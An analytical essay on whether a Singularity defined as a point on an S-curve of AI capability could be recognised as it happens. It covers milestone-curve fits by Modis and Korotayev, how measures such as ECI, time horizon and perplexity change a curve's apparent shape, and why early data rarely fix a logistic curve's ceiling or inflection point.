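# Whether a Singularity Defined as a Point on an S-Curve of Capability Could Be Recognised as It Happens

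## What it means to call the Singularity a point on an S-curve

The technological Singularity is a supposed turning point in history, after which technology, above all artificial intelligence (AI), would have changed human life more deeply than past experience could prepare anyone for. Some writers define it as the event of someone building a machine more intelligent than any person. Others define it as a point on a graph of capability (some measure of what technology, or an AI system, can do) against time, where the curve turns steep, passes a certain steepness, or stops getting steeper.

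*models of singularity extended abstract* (2011) lists the "inflexion point" as one meaning of the Singularity and credits it to Theodore Modis, a physicist turned forecaster. This meaning assumes an S-curve, which rises faster and faster, then more and more slowly towards a limit. The inflexion point is where the rise begins to slow. Calling it a singularity is odd, because in mathematics a singularity is a point where a quantity goes to infinity, and nothing on an S-curve does that.

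It is unclear whether people could identify the Singularity as it happened, even though a point on a graph sounds easy to look up. The answer depends on which point it is and what kind of curve it lies on.

### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

If y is the level of capability at time t, the absolute growth, dy/dt, is the amount y gains per year. The proportional growth rate is that gain divided by y, as in "growth of 20 per cent a year".

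Under exponential growth the gain is in proportion to the current level:

dy/dt = ky, which gives y = y₀e^(kt)

The proportional growth rate is k at every date, so the doubling time (the time y takes to double at its current growth rate) is always ln 2/k, or about 0.69/k. Because both are constant, no moment on the curve differs in kind from any other.

Hyperbolic growth is so fast that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. In the simplest case the gain goes up with the square of the level:

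dy/dt = ky², which gives y = 1/(k(t* − t))

The proportional growth rate is now ky, which rises with y, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. These intervals add up to a finite total, so y becomes infinite at t*. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, retells a toy model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In the model, computers double in speed every two years until AI programs running on them take over the research that makes them faster. The next doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes half a year, and so on, and the speed becomes infinite after four years.

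Nobody expects a quantity to literally become infinite on some date, and rising growth rates don't imply that it would. Ord gives the example of a quantity growing by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If the pattern continues, the quantity grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), which is faster than any exponential but still finite at every date.

The logistic curve is the standard S-curve. It adds one term to the exponential:

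dy/dt = ky(1 − y/L), which gives y = L/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here L is the ceiling, which the curve approaches but never passes, and t₀ is the date when y reaches L/2. While y is tiny compared with L, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is close to exponential. Dividing both sides by y gives the proportional growth rate, k(1 − y/L), which falls linearly from k towards zero as y rises towards L.

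The inflection point is where absolute growth is fastest, after which it starts to slow. Absolute growth is ky − ky²/L, an upside-down parabola in y that peaks at y = L/2, where the proportional growth rate is k(1 − ½), or k/2. So when capability is gaining the most per year, its percentage growth has already fallen to half its early value. The table shows this for a logistic curve that doubles every year at the start.

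| Level, as share of ceiling | Years from inflection point | Proportional growth rate, as share of early value | Absolute growth, as share of its peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −6.6 | 99% | 4% |
| 10% | −3.2 | 90% | 36% |
| 25% | −1.6 | 75% | 75% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 75% | +1.6 | 25% | 75% |
| 90% | +3.2 | 10% | 36% |

Two people watching this curve would disagree about what was happening if one tracked percentage growth and the other tracked absolute yearly gains. The first would see a slowdown from the start and nothing special at the halfway mark. The second would see gains reach a new high each year until the inflection point, though they change little around it. Absolute growth stays within 4 per cent of its peak while capability rises from 40 to 60 per cent of the ceiling, which takes more than a year. Neither would see a plateau, where growth has stopped or nearly stopped,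 and half the rise is still to come at the inflection point.

### How the word came to name a place on a curve

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a 1950s conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of ever faster technical progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge (1993) quotes this recollection in *The Coming Technological Singularity* and remarks that von Neumann apparently still had ordinary progress in mind.

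In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". His definition specifies a level of capability rather than a point on a curve, and the explosion is his forecast of what follows once a machine reaches that level.

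Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, adopted Good's threshold and called it the Singularity. He considered superhuman intelligence its essence and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He also listed signs of its approach: machines would take over higher and higher-level jobs, and ideas that once took decades to spread would take months. If the Singularity was not going to happen, he expected computer hardware performance to begin levelling off in the early 2000s. He thought its arrival might surprise even the researchers who caused it.

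Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer, applied the word to the shape of a growth curve rather than to a machine. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) describes the Singularity as the "nearly vertical phase of exponential growth". He adds that growth rates stay finite and that the break in history is only apparent, as seen by people who can't keep up. He estimates that the pace of fundamental technical change doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. He does not say how many years' worth of progress per year would count as "nearly vertical". An entry on LessWrong, a forum for discussion of AI and rationality, reports that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky sorts the field into three schools: accelerating change (Kurzweil), the event horizon (Vinge) and the intelligence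 explosion (Good). The first rests most directly on a claim about the shape of a curve, so it is the most exposed to the objection that the curve will turn out to be an S.

Kurzweil (2001) argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that when one method of doing something runs out, another replaces it. Computing had already gone through five methods, from the mechanical calculators of the 1890 US census to integrated circuits, without a break in the overall trend. Modis (2012) replies in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that a chain of small S-curves sits inside a larger S-curve, which has its own ceiling. The mathematics doesn't settle the dispute, because a chain of S-curves can follow an exponential for as long as new methods keep coming, and falls below it when they stop.

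### The milestones that Modis and Korotayev fitted

The dispute is unusually direct because both sides used the same data. One of Kurzweil's charts shows 28 milestones that Modis had compiled from the history of the universe, from the Big Bang to the Internet. Modis collected 302 events from fifteen timelines and looked for dates around which they clustered. To calculate change from these dates, he assumed that all 28 milestones were equally important, and that a milestone's importance is the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. The change each milestone brings is then a constant divided by the interval that follows it, so short intervals mean fast change.

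Modis fitted an exponential and a bell-shaped curve to these figures. The bell plots the absolute growth of a logistic, so its peak is the logistic's inflection point, which fell in the mid-1990s. The bell put the next milestones in 2033 and 2078, whereas the exponential put them in 2009 and 2015 and reached infinite change soon after 2022. The bell fitted slightly better, but Modis called this a weak argument. It is weak because the last four intervals are 316, 123, 50 and 45 years, so the case for a turn rests largely on the last one, which didn't shrink as much as the others.

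Andrey Korotayev, who works on mathematical models of long-run history, took 27 of the same milestones and drew a different curve. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, divides one by each interval to get a rate, in milestones per year, and then looks for the hyperbola that passes closest to the rates. The best one is

rate = 2.054/(2029 − t)

with an R² (the share of the variation that the curve accounts for) of 0.999. The formula gives about one milestone per century around 1829, one per thousand years around AD 29, and infinitely many in 2029. A second list, which the Russian physicist Alexander Panov had put together without knowing of Modis's and without sharing a single source with him, gave almost the same equation and the year 2027.

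Modis's exponential and Korotayev's hyperbola are the same kind of curve. Modis plotted the rate by milestone and Korotayev by year, and if each interval between milestones is about half the last one, the rate grows exponentially by milestone and hyperbolically by year. They differ in how they treat the latest data. Modis fits the 45-year interval to a bell curve as the start of a slowdown, but it also fits reasonably well on Korotayev's hyperbola, which gives about 38 years for that interval. One interval isn't enough to tell whether the curve has just turned or is still accelerating towards a slightly later date.

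Korotayev nevertheless agrees with Modis's conclusion. He sees no reason to expect technology to speed up by orders of magnitude around 2029, and more reason to read the date as an inflection point after which change slows. He argues mainly by analogy with world population, which followed the same equation for centuries. The version that Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published in 1960 had population reaching infinity on 13 November 2026, but population left the curve in the early 1970s. Korotayev dates that turn to 1973, for both population and the world economy, and holds that the evolution of complexity has begun to slow as well.

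The analogy is reasonable, but the claim that an inflection point is coming rests entirely on it, because a hyperbola has none. A fitted date of 2029 gives only a deadline, since, as Ord notes, something outside a model has to take over before the model reaches its singularity. That may happen long before, as it did with population growth, which left its hyperbolic curve more than fifty years ahead of its deadline. LePoire's *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity*, which follows Korotayev's reading, leaves open how close a system gets to the singular date before its curve bends. So "about 2027 to 2029" should not be read as an estimate of when the inflection point comes.

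Other estimates vary widely. Korotayev reports that Sergey Grinchenko found a singular point in 1981 using his own milestone series, and that Panov's own calculation gave 2004 for the list on which Korotayev's method gives 2027. Modis's peak has also moved. About twenty years after his first forecast, Modis, in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, took the absence of the milestones that the exponential predicted by 2018 as evidence for the S-curve, and suggested that the milestone due around 2033 might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics and other fields. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, uses 14 milestones since the taming of fire, counts AI as one that has already arrived, places the peak "around our times" and expects the next milestone in about 2050 to 2052. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*,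 again places the peak at about the present. The lists differ, so this isn't a clean test of one method. Still, the estimated inflection point moved from the mid-1990s in 2012 to roughly the present in 2026, so its date has not been firmly established.

Modis raises a more basic objection to his own work, which is that people remember recent events in more detail than distant ones. If the compilers of a list keep, say, three events from the last hundred years, three from the last thousand and three from the last ten thousand, the intervals shrink towards the present as a hyperbola requires, whatever actually happened, and the curve reaches infinity close to the date of compilation. Korotayev had doubts about the choice and dating of the milestones, but overcame them because two independent lists agreed. However, two compilers can share this bias even if they have no source in common. The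 milestone series show how the inflection-point reading arose, but are poor evidence that any such point exists.

### Four thresholds

"The Singularity" on a curve of capability could refer to at least four different points.

The first candidate is the point at which capability reaches a set level, such as AI systems matching human experts across a stated range of work. Good's and Vinge's definitions are of this type. To recognise this point, an observer needs a fair comparison between machines and people on that work, but does not need to know anything about the shape of the curve.

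The point could instead be defined by a speed of progress, such as twice the earlier pace. To recognise it, an observer would have to know both the earlier and present pace in the same unit, and know that the increase was more than a temporary burst. The definition must also specify whether it means absolute or proportional growth. On an exponential curve, absolute growth doubles whenever capability doubles, so reaching twice the pace in that sense is routine. Proportional growth never rises on a single logistic curve, so if it doubled, capability would have left the old curve. This would be an upward bend, meaning a lasting increase in the rate of growth. An observer also cannot infer the shape of the curve from the speed of progress. Ord notes that if AI made research run ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress along the same curve, compressed in time.

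To identify the inflection point as it happens, an observer would have to know either the ceiling, to check that capability has reached half of it, or future yearly gains, to check that none will be larger than this year's.

The remaining candidate is the "knee", where the curve seems to turn steep. Kurzweil defines it as the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable, and in 2005 he thought technology was beginning to reach it. The apparent knee of an exponential shifts with the scale of the graph, so observers would need to agree on what counts as noticeable. Modis reads the knee more generously, as the moment when growth starts to affect society seriously, and puts it at 7 to 13 per cent of the ceiling in his examples. On the curve in the table, that is roughly three to four years before the inflection point.

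These points can lie far apart, and their order isn't fixed. Ord sketches one plausible path for AI that helps to build better AI. Capability first grows exponentially at the speed of human research. Growth then speeds up as machines take over the work, settles into a faster exponential, and slows only when capability nears some ceiling. On that path, progress would reach twice its earlier pace early on, and the inflection point would come near the end. AI could reach the level of human experts anywhere in between, or never, if that level is above the ceiling.

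### Recognising, predicting and dating

Knowing when such a point comes can mean predicting it, recognising it or dating it. Predicting it means naming the time beforehand. Recognising it means saying, from the evidence available at that time and with a tolerable risk of error, that it has just come. Dating it means working out afterwards when it came, using data from before and after it.

Prediction, dating and recognition can easily occur separately. Modis's forecast in 2002 that change was about to stop accelerating was a prediction. Korotayev's date of 1973 was assigned in retrospect, using decades of later population figures. Kurzweil's statement that the knee was beginning in 2005 was a claim to recognition, as is Modis's that complexity may now be at its peak, though such claims may be wrong. Vinge's expectation that the Singularity would surprise its own makers concerns only prediction.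 Researchers who had not foreseen a superhuman machine might still recognise one within the week by testing it.

An inflection point allows no such test, and recognising one can take a long time. In Modis's scheme, the size of a milestone depends on the interval that follows it, so nobody can know how much change the latest milestone brought until the next one arrives. He places the Internet milestone in 1995, and his S-curve put the next one in 2033.

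## Whether the bend depends on how capability is measured

Changing the scale on which a curve is drawn can move its inflection point or remove it. This is a problem for capability because, unlike length, it has no natural scale, and the usual measures of AI give differently shaped curves for the same progress.

### One logistic curve on four scales

Take the logistic curve tabulated in the previous section, with its inflection point at half its ceiling, L. If someone plots ln y instead of y, the slope becomes the proportional growth rate, which falls from beginning to end, so the curve bends downward everywhere and has no inflection point. Another option is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ground covered divided by the ground left. Putting the logistic formula into it gives

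ln(y/(L − y)) = k(t − t₀)

which is a straight line. Squaring y has a different effect. The curve of y² still has an inflection point, but it comes when y is at two-thirds of its ceiling, which on this curve is exactly one year later. The table shows the gain over each year on all four scales.

| Years from midpoint | y, as share of ceiling | Gain in y (points) | Gain in y² (points) | Gain in ln y | Gain in log-odds |
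|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 11% | | | | |
| −2 | 20% | 8.9 | 2.8 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| −1 | 33% | 13.3 | 7.1 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 50% | 16.7 | 13.9 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| +1 | 67% | 16.7 | 19.4 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| +2 | 80% | 13.3 | 19.6 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| +3 | 89% | 8.9 | 15.0 | 0.11 | 0.69 |

All four scales rank systems in the same order, so rankings alone give no reason to prefer one scale. An ordinary change of units, which multiplies every value by a constant or adds a constant to it, doesn't move the inflection point. The point moves only when the capability axis is stretched unevenly, and enough uneven stretching can give any steadily rising curve the shape of any other.

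Kurzweil's knee is less robust, because even changing the height of the graph moves it. Kurzweil estimates that the pace of technical change doubles every decade. Suppose that the pace in 2000 is 1, and that people see the curve take off when it reaches 5 per cent of the graph's height. The knee then comes in 2000 if the vertical axis runs up to 20, in 2033 if it runs up to 200, and in 1967 if it runs up to 2. Modis points out that an exponential is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, and so has no knee.

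Modis offers a firmer substitute, the point where an exponential clearly diverges from the logistic it resembles. The exponential is 15 per cent higher than the logistic when the logistic has reached 13 per cent of its ceiling. Stretching the graph vertically does not move that point, but nobody can locate it without knowing the ceiling.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Scales differ in which comparisons they support. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the finishing places in a race. On an interval scale, equal steps also represent equal differences in the thing measured. Going from 10 °C to 20 °C is the same rise as going from 20 °C to 30 °C, though 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, because the zero is arbitrary. A ratio scale, such as length or temperature in kelvin, also has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense.

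To find an inflection point, an observer must compare this year's gain with last year's, which requires at least an interval scale, with equal units. Percentage growth requires a ratio scale, because adding 100 to every score would leave the yearly gains unchanged but shrink all the percentages. The argument that AI capability has no scale with equal units depends on how researchers construct their measures.

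The simplest measure is the score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, random guessing scores 25 per cent. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that about 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent in 2020. Its successor GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent in 2023, followed by GPT-4o with 88.7 per cent in 2024 and GPT-4.1 with 90.2 per cent in 2025.

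These scores follow an S-curve whose ceiling is a property of the exam. The last two gains, 2.3 points and 1.5 points, look like a slowdown. On a log-odds scale that runs from 25 to 93.5 per cent, the same gains are 0.43 and 0.40, so progress looks nearly steady. If the highest possible score is 92 per cent instead of 93.5, the second gain is larger than the first on this scale, and progress was speeding up.

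### Why ECI looks straight and time horizon curves upward

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here a is the benchmark's discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates models of similar ability. Epoch AI estimates C, D and a together from the results of roughly 200 models on about 50 benchmarks. It then sets the scale by convention, assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5. On an earlier version of the scale, Epoch AI estimated that the best models improved by about 0.6 units a year. Neither version has a true zero, so scores of 150 and 130 don't mean that GPT-5 is 15 per cent more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

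The link function turns a gap in capability into a score. Epoch AI uses the logistic function, with capability in place of time. If C rises by the same amount every year, scores on each benchmark follow an S-curve while ECI follows a straight line, as the log-odds did in the table.

The link function also determines which gains count as equal. Suppose a = 1 and four successive models score 50, 73, 88 and 95 per cent on one benchmark. The logistic link puts their capabilities at 0, 1, 2 and 3 units above the benchmark's difficulty, in three equal steps. A link based on the bell curve, which psychologists also use, gives steps of 0.62, 0.56 and 0.49, so progress appears to slow gradually. Switching between these links would change the long-run trend in ECI only a little, because models that score near the top of one benchmark usually score near the middle of a harder one.

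A more drastic swap is to measure capability as c = e^C and difficulty as d = e^D. The formula becomes

score = cᵃ/(cᵃ + dᵃ)

and predicts exactly the same score for every model on every benchmark. The four capabilities are now 1, 2.7, 7.4 and 20 times the benchmark's difficulty, and steady progress has become exponential. No benchmark result could show which version is right.

Even choosing between these versions assumes that the link between capability and score has the same shape on every benchmark, apart from shifting and stretching. Without that assumption, the scores give at most a ranking of the models. The assumption is doubtful, because a rise from 88 to 95 per cent may take a large improvement in capability on one benchmark and a small one on another.

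The other well-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, first times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its chance of success:

chance of success = 1/(1 + e^(−a(ln h − ln t)))

where t is the time a person needs and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h the exponent is zero and the chance is one half. This is the formula for ECI with ln h as the capability and ln t as the difficulty. Epoch AI publishes the capability itself and METR publishes its exponential, so the same steady progress appears as a straight line on one chart and as a steepening curve on the other. Kwa (2025) and colleagues at METR found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years, which is a straight line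 once the axis is logarithmic. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) takes logarithms of the time horizon before fitting any trend, for this reason.

Time horizon has one advantage over ECI, which is that minutes have a meaning outside the test, but it is hard to believe that equal steps in minutes are equal steps in capability. METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of its successor, Opus 4.6, at 719. That one version update added more minutes than all earlier progress in AI, but only 1.3 doublings.

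The exponential may come from measuring tasks by how long people take to do them. When a problem gets somewhat harder, the time a person needs often multiplies, so steady growth in a model's ability would let it handle exponentially longer tasks. The times also depend on who does the work. METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as its hired testers on tasks from METR's own code. A LessWrong post, *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence*, adds that longer tasks tend to need more specialist knowledge and harder problem-solving, so the measure mixes these with length.

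Joining easy and hard tests into one scale can produce a bend. If a model gets each step of a task right 95 per cent of the time, it completes a 20-step task 36 per cent of the time. At 98 per cent per step, it completes 67 per cent. A 3-point gain on single steps becomes a 31-point gain on long tasks, so steady improvement can look like acceleration when a model moves from short tasks to long ones. METR's task set begins with short single actions, and the benchmarks behind ECI shifted towards multi-step reasoning around 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that progress accelerated that year by 90 per cent on ECI and 40 per cent on time horizon. Some of that acceleration may come from the tests, so the agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence of a real bend than it appears.

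### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a way to measure capability without an exam. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. The model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A lower loss is better. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so loss is also called "log-perplexity".

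*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that a model's intelligence comes mainly from learning to predict, and that other methods mostly harness that intelligence. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted developers to compare models by loss and base shared safety standards on it. Eight days later, *People must remain in control of the future*, by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, with proof of adequate safeguards required to pass each limit. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), Altman and Brockman described perplexity as the "closest approximation of model IQ" but did not say where the first limit should be.

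A cap on loss sets a threshold for the level of loss, so it doesn't need a scale with equal units. It needs only that a model with lower loss be more capable, which Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disputes. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149. A falling cap on loss would therefore stop GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

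Loss and Anthropic's index measure different things, which is a deeper problem than unequal units. Rescaling never changes which of two models comes first, so it cannot turn loss into the index.

Kaplan also objects that developers could easily evade the limit by making the loss look worse without weakening the model. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives an extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z and so has infinite perplexity, however capable it is. Kaplan's other objection is that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce AI that departs from human intentions.

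To estimate how much progress a cap on loss would miss, Ivanov also took 19 reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) whose weights anyone can download, and predicted each one's ECI from its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, ECI still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year that the best such models gained overall. If this carries over to the leading companies' models, and Ivanov is not sure it does, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

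The date at which progress seems to have sped up also depends on the measure. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures OpenAI published for 13 models and found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in loss. Someone who followed only loss would have seen a near-plateau in 2024 and 2025, when ECI was climbing faster than before, and would have dated the acceleration nearly two years later than someone who followed ECI.

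The newer bend has no clear counterpart in ECI. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use longer output. Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve could be an artefact, partly because OpenAI measured loss on its own code and recent models train more heavily on code. Ivanov's results were much the same for web text, code and other material, which makes the choice of text less concerning, though those results came from other companies' models.

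### Scales with a meaning of their own

Some scales are less arbitrary than ECI. Two one-hour jobs cost an employer as much as one two-hour job at the same wage, so hours of paid work and money both have equal units and a true zero. A bend in the hours of work that AI replaces, or in the income it earns, would be a real bend in that quantity. Modis and Kurzweil, for instance, both measured the output of the US economy in inflation-adjusted dollars. Kurzweil saw an exponential, while Modis fitted a logistic that would begin to slow from 2013. Because they used the same unit, later figures could settle their disagreement.

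Measures with meaningful units cover something narrower than overall capability. Revenue can level off while models keep improving, if competition drives prices down. Time horizon is measured in hours, but a model that can manage a two-hour task doesn't necessarily do twice the work of one that can manage a one-hour task. Research output is even harder to measure, because counting papers gives a minor result the same weight as a major one. Modis similarly had to assume that all his milestones were equally important.

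A threshold of speed still works if people agree on the scale in advance. Data can clearly meet or fail to meet "twice the earlier yearly gain in ECI", but someone who had chosen loss would get a different date. An abrupt change depends less on the choice of scale. A smooth rescaling multiplies the slopes just before and just after the break by the same factor, so a pace that suddenly doubles on one scale also doubles on any smooth rescaling of it. The sevenfold break in loss would be just as large in perplexity at the moment of the break. Gradual acceleration, however, can become a steady pace or a slowdown on a suitably stretched axis.

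Speed can also be defined without equal units, by comparing two times for the same progress. Suppose researchers would need a year to get from one model to a certain better one, and help from AI cuts this to six months. They are working twice as fast on any scale, because the start and finish are the same in both cases. Kaplan's proposal includes tracking one such measure, the amount by which AI speeds up AI research. The slower time has to be estimated, because nobody sees the same researchers make the same progress without AI.

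Defining the singularity as a set level of capability depends least on the choice of scale. If AI systems match human experts across a stated range of work, stretching the capability axis changes neither that fact nor the date it happens. The definition must still name the work, because different measures can rank the same models differently. GPT-4.5 is ahead of o3 by loss but behind it on Anthropic's index.

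Even after everyone has agreed on a unit, the position of the knee still depends on the height of the graph. The position of the inflection point does not, but this helps only for quantities that have equal units, such as dollars earned or barrels of oil pumped. For capability in general, with no unit specified, the inflection point has no date that anyone could recognise.

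## What data from before the bend can reveal

Suppose capability is measured in an agreed unit, such as dollars earned or hours of work, and follows an S-curve. Measurements from well before the inflection point then give a good estimate of the early growth rate, but not of the ceiling or the date of the inflection point, because whatever will eventually slow the growth has hardly begun to affect it.

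Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain this with a general equation for S-curves:

dy/dt = k · H(y) · y

Here k is the early growth rate, and the damping function H(y) is the fraction of that rate remaining when the quantity reaches level y. H starts at 1 and falls to 0 at the ceiling, L. For the logistic curve, H is the straight line 1 − y/L, but H can have many other shapes.

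The ceiling is the level where H reaches zero, and the inflection point is where H(y) · y is largest. Both depend on H at high levels of y, but an observer can only calculate H at levels y has already reached, by dividing the current growth rate by the early one. When a logistic curve is at 1 per cent of its ceiling, H is 0.99, so the observer has to detect a 1 per cent fall in the growth rate.

### Curves that coincide until they bend

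In the worst case there is no early slowdown to find. Sandberg and colleagues consider the family

H(y) = min(1, 2 − 2y/L)

where "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. Below L/2 the smaller number is 1, so growth is purely exponential. Above L/2, H falls so steeply that absolute growth starts to shrink at once. The inflection point is therefore at exactly L/2, and nothing in the curve gives warning of it.

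Curves from this family with the same k and the same starting level, but ceilings of 1, 2 and 5, coincide exactly until y reaches 0.5, so no one could distinguish them below that level, even with infinitely many perfect measurements. If the quantity doubles every year, doubling the ceiling delays the inflection point by exactly one year, and a ceiling ten times as high delays it by 3.3 years.

Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if data can determine its value. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (Sharp, Browning and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes structural identifiability, where unlimited, noise-free data would be enough, from practical identifiability, which depends on the data people have. In the family above, L isn't even structurally identifiable from data below L/2.

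Two real processes can look the same early on and then diverge if the start and the end of the growth have different causes. Sandberg and colleagues simulated two epidemics, each in a population made up of a small group (10 per cent) and a large one (90 per cent). In one, most of the large group was immune. In the other, none of the large group was immune, but its members took ten days to become infectious instead of one. The two case counts were indistinguishable for 18 days and then diverged sharply. At most 25 per cent of people could catch the disease in the first epidemic, against 99 per cent in the second. New technologies may behave similarly, because the enthusiasts who buy first can differ from everyone else.

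Data up to the inflection point don't determine the ceiling either. Sandberg and colleagues also draw four curves that are identical up to the inflection point and then slow down at different rates. The curves' ceilings range from 1.3 to 2 times their level at that point.

### Small errors on a logistic curve

The logistic curve is easier in principle. Because its damping function is a straight line, any piece of the line determines the rest, and three perfect readings are enough to find k, L and the inflection point. If the readings y₁, y₂ and y₃ are equally spaced in time, the ceiling is given by

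1/L = (1/(y₁y₃) − 1/y₂²) / (1/y₁ + 1/y₃ − 2/y₂)

A logistic curve that has a ceiling of 100 and doubles every year at the start reads 1.54, 3.03 and 5.88 at six, five and four years before its inflection point. From these three readings, the formula gives the correct ceiling of 100. The table shows the ceiling it gives if only the last reading is slightly wrong.

| Error in last reading | Estimated ceiling | Estimated years from last reading to inflection point |
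|---|---|---|
| 1% too low | 60 | 3.2 |
| None | 100 | 4.0 |
| 1% too high | 313 | 5.8 |
| 2% too high | None | Never |

An error of 2 per cent is enough to remove the ceiling altogether, because the readings then fit growth that is slightly faster than exponential. More readings would help, but they would have to overcome the same weakness. While y is small, the logistic formula is close to

y ≈ Le^(−kt₀) · e^(kt)

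in which L and t₀ (the date of the inflection point) appear only in one combined factor. Doubling the ceiling and moving the inflection point one doubling time later leaves the early curve almost unchanged. When Sandberg and colleagues plotted how well different pairs of L and t₀ fitted a slightly noisy curve, the best pairs formed a long trench instead of a single low point.

Fisher information measures how precisely data can determine a parameter, based on how much the expected data change when the parameter changes. Sandberg and colleagues report a calculation by Daly and colleagues for an S-shaped growth model. Early measurements were sensitive to the growth rate k and almost insensitive to the ceiling L, and this reversed as the curve passed its inflection point. The logistic formula shows why. If the starting level is known and very low, raising L by 10 per cent raises y by only about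 0.5 per cent when y is at 5 per cent of the ceiling, but by about 5 per cent at the inflection point and 9 per cent near the top. The effect of k is proportional to the share of the ceiling still to be covered, so it shrinks as the curve levels off.

This is a problem for recognising an inflection point, but much less of one for recognising when progress reaches a set speed. Checking whether capability is growing twice as fast as before requires the current growth rate, which early data provide.

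In *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, the applied mathematician John D. Cook (2025) tested how much of the curve a forecaster needs to see. He generated data from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and an inflection point at time 0, and added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The fitting program was given the logistic form and only had to find the parameters. It failed to find an answer with 16 points between times −5 and −2, and also with points up to time 0. With points up to time 2, when the curve is at 88 per cent of its ceiling, the estimated ceilings ranged from 0.83 to 1.70. With points up to time 3, at 95 per cent, they ranged from 0.90 to 1.18.

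Cook's errors are large relative to the early values, because the curve is below 0.12 until time −2. Errors proportional to y would distort these values less. Failure to converge is also partly a software problem, and a reader of the post got usable answers from the left end by giving the program loose prior assumptions. With 10,000 points from the left end, that reader's estimate of the growth rate narrowed to between 0.91 and 1.01, but the ceiling and the inflection point remained poorly determined.

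The same thing happens with real populations. *Population Dynamics and Conservation Implications of the Naturally Rewilded Milu Deer* fits a logistic curve to a growing herd in China by two methods. The estimated growth rates differ by 1.3 per cent and the ceilings by 8.7 per cent, although both fits account for more than 98 per cent of the variation. An exponential curve, which has no ceiling, fits the data almost equally well, so the agreement between the two ceiling estimates is weaker evidence for either than it seems.

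Liyanage, Chowell and colleagues (2025) reached a more optimistic result in *Structural and Practical Identifiability of Phenomenological Growth Models for Epidemic Forecasting*. They found that several S-curve models were identifiable both in principle and from data on monkeypox, COVID-19 and Ebola. This doesn't contradict the simulations, because the monkeypox data, for example, run through the peak and into the decline, which a forecaster before the bend can't yet see. Some of the errors are also implausibly small. With 20 per cent noise in the weekly monkeypox counts, one model recovered the final size of the epidemic to within about 0.002 per cent on average.

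### Why fits place the bend at the present

Fits to early data are also biased towards placing the inflection point too early. Sandberg and colleagues simulated a contagion and repeatedly fitted a logistic curve to the growing case count. The true inflection point came at about time 20. Until then, each new fit placed it close to the date of the forecast, so the contagion always seemed about to slow down.

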